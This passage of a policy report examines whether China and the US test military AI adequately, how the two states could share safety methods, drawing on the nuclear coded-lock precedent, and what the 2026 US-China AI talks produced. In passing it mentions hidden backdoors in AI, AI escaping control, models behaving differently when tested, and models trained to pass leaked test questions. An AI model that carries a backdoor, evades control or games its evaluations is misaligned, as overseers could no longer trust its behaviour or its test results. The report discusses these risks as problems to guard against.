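*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found many Chinese experts uneasy about using AI they could not trust. They feared that it might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack their own forces, and they thought their military's standards and testing were not good enough. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at the center, told Lawfare that he spent about six months reading Chinese journal articles on AI and warfare for the study, to check beliefs like many Americans' fear that China will cut corners on testing because it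 feels it has to catch up.

More recent writing emphasizes speed. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals and newspapers linked to the Chinese military. Many were about using AI to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. Xi Jinping told military delegates in March 2025 to "accelerate the development of new quality combat power", a term that one general said includes AI. A professor at a Chinese military university wrote of opening a new generational gap with the forces of developed countries.

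The same articles also describe practical problems, including too little data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. They raise concerns about hidden backdoors and about "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software selects. But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or AI escaping control, concerns that the experts in the earlier study had raised. The two reviews covered different publications, so this may not mean that Chinese officers have stopped worrying.

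The military's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, also warned in April 2025 that commanders could become too dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data (Defense One, 2025). It proposed adding deception to simulations so that commanders learn when to overrule the software. A Chinese air force drone regiment had already mixed decoys with real targets in its drills in 2023. This is useful training, and it could also test recognition software if the regiment recorded the software's mistakes.

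### Party control

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, points out that whenever *PLA Daily* discusses AI and command, it repeats that machines will not replace commanders. Political control gives the Communist Party a reason to mean this, since it can hold an officer, but not a program, responsible for a decision.

Xi Jinping's purges have removed many experienced commanders, and an article on the Australian air force's site Runway argues that China is turning to AI to make up for the loss. Probasco and colleagues think China's military wants decision software partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. Leaders who distrust their officers may be slow to believe them when they say the software is wrong.

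Runway's article adds that political pressure distorts the data these systems depend on. In an earlier case, the Soviet Union built a computer system in the 1980s to predict an American surprise attack. Scharre told Rodriguez that its handlers judged KGB agents by the information they brought in, so the agents filled it with worthless reports, a problem that careful testing of the software would not have fixed.

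### Whether China is cutting tests

The short deadlines in the Chinese military's requests to suppliers may reflect early testing rather than a race. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons among the requests, and think the military expected little from many of the projects. Buying a cheap prototype quickly to see whether it works is a way of testing early, much as GAO recommends. This would cut safety margins only if units started using the prototypes in operations without further trials, and the requests don't show whether that happened.

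No public source establishes that China is skipping tests to keep up with the United States, or that it is testing thoroughly. The procurement requests exclude classified purchases. Journal articles may not reflect what units do, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and *PLA Daily* prints what the leadership wants officers to read. An engineer who thought Xi's priorities were causing dangerous haste would have good reason not to publish that view. The complaints about weak standards suggest that China's military may instead test its AI poorly because it has not yet built the means to test it well. That would also be dangerous, but rivalry would not be the cause and American restraint would do little to fix it.

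### Racing in words and in practice

The Chinese and American militaries buy most things in ways that a country in a desperate race would not accept. Many of China's procurement requests exclude new companies, and the Pentagon takes 12 years to acquire a major weapon. Yet Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT* quotes Chinese strategists on the need to "seize the commanding heights of future military competition", and American officials use similar language.

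Official enthusiasm for AI can even slow its adoption. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its AI office into its research division and called the move part of an "AI-first push". In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the move would slow adoption by sending AI projects through the ordinary budget process. Plumb used to run the office, so she had a stake in its rank. She and Horowitz also rejected the idea that the Pentagon must choose between speed and responsible use. They cited a command-and-control programme in which troops worked directly with engineers and had a basic version within 18 months.

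For large weapons, then, talk of a race probably affects budgets and speeches more than delivery dates, but it could matter much more for software. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies allowed to supply advanced AI models to its most secret networks from one to eight. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon did not expand its evaluation staff or facilities to match. A language model needs no shipyard or Chinese batteries, so fewer of Steckler's bottlenecks apply, and testing may be the longest step left. A month of tests is less than 1 per cent of a 12-year programme, but it is the entire schedule for a model that Hegseth wants in use within 30 days of its release.

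## Sharing safety methods with rival states

If China's military lacks the means to test its AI well, sharing American test methods might help. The United States has helped a rival make its nuclear weapons safer before.

### When help pays

A state has a selfish reason to help its rival prevent accidents if those accidents could hurt it too. In one version of the worked example, both states cut testing short and half of each 40-point loss fell on the other side, so each state lost an average of 4 points from its rival's failures. If one state gave its rival a method that halved the chance of a failure, the expected loss from the rival's failures would fall from 4 points to 2 for each state.

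Sharing safety methods with a rival state may make it stronger, because a more reliable weapon is usually a better one. The state that shares them may also reveal how its own weapons work and where they are weak.

A rival that thinks its weapon has become safer may also take risks it used to avoid, as in Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races. When each state in the worked example bore its own loss of 40, both tested fully, because short testing would have brought a gain of 6 but an average loss of 8. If both states acquire a fix that halves the chance of failure, the average loss from short testing falls to 4. Both then switch to short testing, and each ends at −4 instead of 0.

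Sharing quicker test methods avoids this problem, because they make skipping tests less tempting, but it also lets the rival field good weapons sooner.

### Telling Moscow about coded locks

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech in Michigan about permissive action links, the coded locks that President Kennedy had ordered for nuclear weapons in NATO commands. The administration wanted the Soviet Union to take similar precautions.

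A Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could have killed millions of Americans and started a nuclear war. A code lock on the warhead made that less likely without making the warhead more powerful or accurate. Knowing that the locks existed did not help anyone open one, because their security depended on the code. Learning about the American locks might also have reassured Moscow that West German troops could not fire the American warheads assigned to them.

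The United States shared the idea of the switch but not its designs. Soviet engineers could build their own once they knew what it was for. It is hard to tell how much the speech contributed to the locks the Soviet Union later installed, since the Soviet government distrusted its officers and had its own reasons to want such locks.

The locks also made a risky deployment more acceptable, since Kennedy had made further deliveries of nuclear weapons to allies conditional on plans for the locks.

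### Russian warheads after the Cold War

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, trains were carrying thousands of warheads back to Russia from the other republics, and the Russian government could barely pay the soldiers who guarded them. The US Congress created a programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, that paid for armoured blankets to protect the warheads, safer railway wagons and, later, fences and alarms at storage sites. In December 1994 the United States and Russia agreed that their weapons laboratories could exchange unclassified information on warhead safety and security.

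Most of the equipment protected a warhead from the outside, so American engineers didn't need to see the Russian designs or reveal their own. Russia ended most of the joint security work after it annexed Crimea in 2014.

### Refusals to China and Pakistan

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was eager to learn. But when China sought help with coded locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused, partly because officials feared that the locks would teach China too much about American warheads. By then engineers were building the locks deep inside the weapon, so explaining one meant explaining part of the warhead around it.

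American and Chinese laboratories worked together on tracking nuclear material until the end of the 1990s, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Later co-operation kept to less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese experts from 2014 to 2020, which included security against nuclear terrorism. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Rivalry has since derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that helped bring experts from both countries to the centre in July 2026.

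After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might seize a Pakistani nuclear weapon. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Bush administration had secretly spent almost $100 million on helicopters, night-vision goggles, nuclear detectors and other help for Pakistan in guarding its arsenal. The administration did not share the locks used on American nuclear weapons, because American lawyers thought that doing so might break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids helping any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to acquire nuclear weapons. Pakistan also feared that the Americans might have hidden a switch in the locks that could disable its weapons.

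Harold Agnew, the physicist who realised that Sandia's switch could serve as a lock, told the newspaper that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with locks. The treaty cannot explain the refusal to help China, because China is one of the five recognised powers.

### Ding's explanation

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He asks why the United States shared its methods with Moscow, before and after the Soviet collapse, but withheld the locks from China and Pakistan, when it stood to gain from safer weapons in all four cases.

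His answer depends on how complex the technology is. Engineers can copy a simple safety device once they know the general idea. A complex device also requires tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain through practice and cannot fully write down. To pass it on, engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time and discuss details close to their secrets, which they will do only if they trust each other.

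| Case | Safety technology | Trust between the scientists | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1960s | Simple early locks | Little needed | United States shared the idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex protection for warheads | Grew through joint laboratory work | Extensive help |
| China, 1990s | Complex modern locks | Only beginning to form | Refusal |
| Pakistan, 2000s | Complex modern locks | Weak | Other equipment, but no locks |

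The theory fits all four cases, but so do other explanations. Russia in the 1990s was poor and no longer behaved like an enemy, so the United States had less to lose by helping it. China's request came within a few years of the killings around Tiananmen Square, when any military help would have been hard to defend in Congress. The Soviet Union in 1962 was the only active rival the United States helped, and it received only an idea. Ding's cases therefore support sharing simple safety ideas during an intense rivalry much more than sharing complex ones.

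### What states could share about AI

A coded lock is unusually easy to share with a rival because it controls who can use a weapon without making the weapon work better. Methods for testing AI are harder to share because most of them also help engineers improve it, and some reveal much more than others.

| Method | What sharing it would reveal | What it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| General test principles | Very little, since many are public | The rival's test standards and the reliability of its weapons |
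| Incident reports | That a system exists, where it operates and perhaps how to fool it | Each side's ability to recognise an accident and avoid the same fault |
| Evaluation techniques | Which faults the helper can and cannot detect | The rival's knowledge of when its models fail |
| Tools for one model or weapon | Details of the design | That model or weapon directly |

In Directive 3000.09, the United States already publishes the general principle that safety tests should be repeated after every retraining, and a Chinese officer can read it without a sharing agreement. An exchange would add most by explaining how testers apply such principles when time is short.

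An incident report can be a warning, an explanation or both. If a drone strays across a border, its owner can tell the other side that the software failed and that no attack is under way. This could prevent a battle without revealing what went wrong. Explaining the fault would help the rival check its own software, which may have the same fault if it was trained on the outputs of an American model. But a rival that learns that image-recognition software misses white tanks on snow could also exploit the fault by painting its tanks white.

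Some evaluation techniques are simple enough to share as ideas. For example, a military could tell a rival that it tests its human checkers by planting mistakes in target lists, but keep the results secret. It should not share the test questions for a model, because the rival could train its model to answer them without making it safer. Detecting whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested is much harder. If researchers rely on tacit knowledge to do this, Ding's theory implies that they could teach it only through long joint work.

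Tools built for one system are the least promising to share. A simulator of a drone's sensors would show a rival what the drone can see, and a program that monitors one model's internal workings may be useless on another. The rival would also suspect a hidden back door, as Pakistan did with the locks for nuclear weapons.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also starts from the coded locks. It suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical co-operation and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting instead. This is a sensible default, but some technical methods give away less than some incident reports. Sharing the method of planting mistakes in a target list would reveal almost nothing about a weapon, whereas a detailed incident report could reveal exactly how to defeat one.

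Former American officials argue that discussing AI safety also gives Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Chinese officials can use the talks to learn about the United States in the same way, so each side has a reason to listen more than it talks. Trust may come more easily in unofficial meetings. R. David Edelman had spent seven years in one such dialogue on AI and national security when Brookings interviewed him for *From Geneva* in the summer of 2026.

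### Declarations on military AI

Most international statements on military AI include general testing principles. In 2023 the United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under it, states should test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, and check that systems that keep learning do not lose critical safety features. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, but China and Russia had not. The declaration does not require states to share test results with each other.

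The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Support for the summits' statements has shrunk.

| REAIM summit | Statement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action, about 60 states | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action, about 60 states | Joined | Did not join |
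| A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles, 35 of the 85 states present | Did not join | Did not join |

The principles signed in A Coruña, Spain, encourage states to assess risks, test systems robustly and, where security allows, exchange information about national oversight. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The states that signed can still learn from each other, but the two states with the most military AI did not sign.

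A binding treaty looks even less likely. More than 120 countries favour one that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others, according to an article from the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute. But the United States is among a small group of powerful states that oppose even discussing it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no joint commitments. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). The statement did not cover how either country tests the software in its warning systems, and that software could mislead the person who makes the decision.

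The US and Chinese governments have talked much more about AI in 2026, mainly through economic officials. At a summit in Beijing in May, they discussed best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state groups, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In September they held a first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

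When Xi visited Washington later that month, the governments agreed to hold further talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side's actions easier for the other to understand. A warning channel can work without inspections because its users mainly need to believe each other during an emergency, though they also need to know when to call. By 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI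 Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The closest the United States and China have come to sharing test methods is a plan that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described on 10 November. He expected them to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Companies release models to customers, so the plan seems to concern commercial AI more than weapons, though it could still matter to armed forces that build on the same models. There seems to be no public account of what, if anything, they have exchanged.

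Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His wording varied from "any military decisions", which would affect every drone strike, to a ban on launching a "major military operation" without a person, which might not affect any.

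China's official account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

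Even the wider version of the pledge, as Bessent described it, would not require any software to be tested. An officer could approve a target proposed by software that nobody had properly tested, and the strike would still comply with the pledge. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
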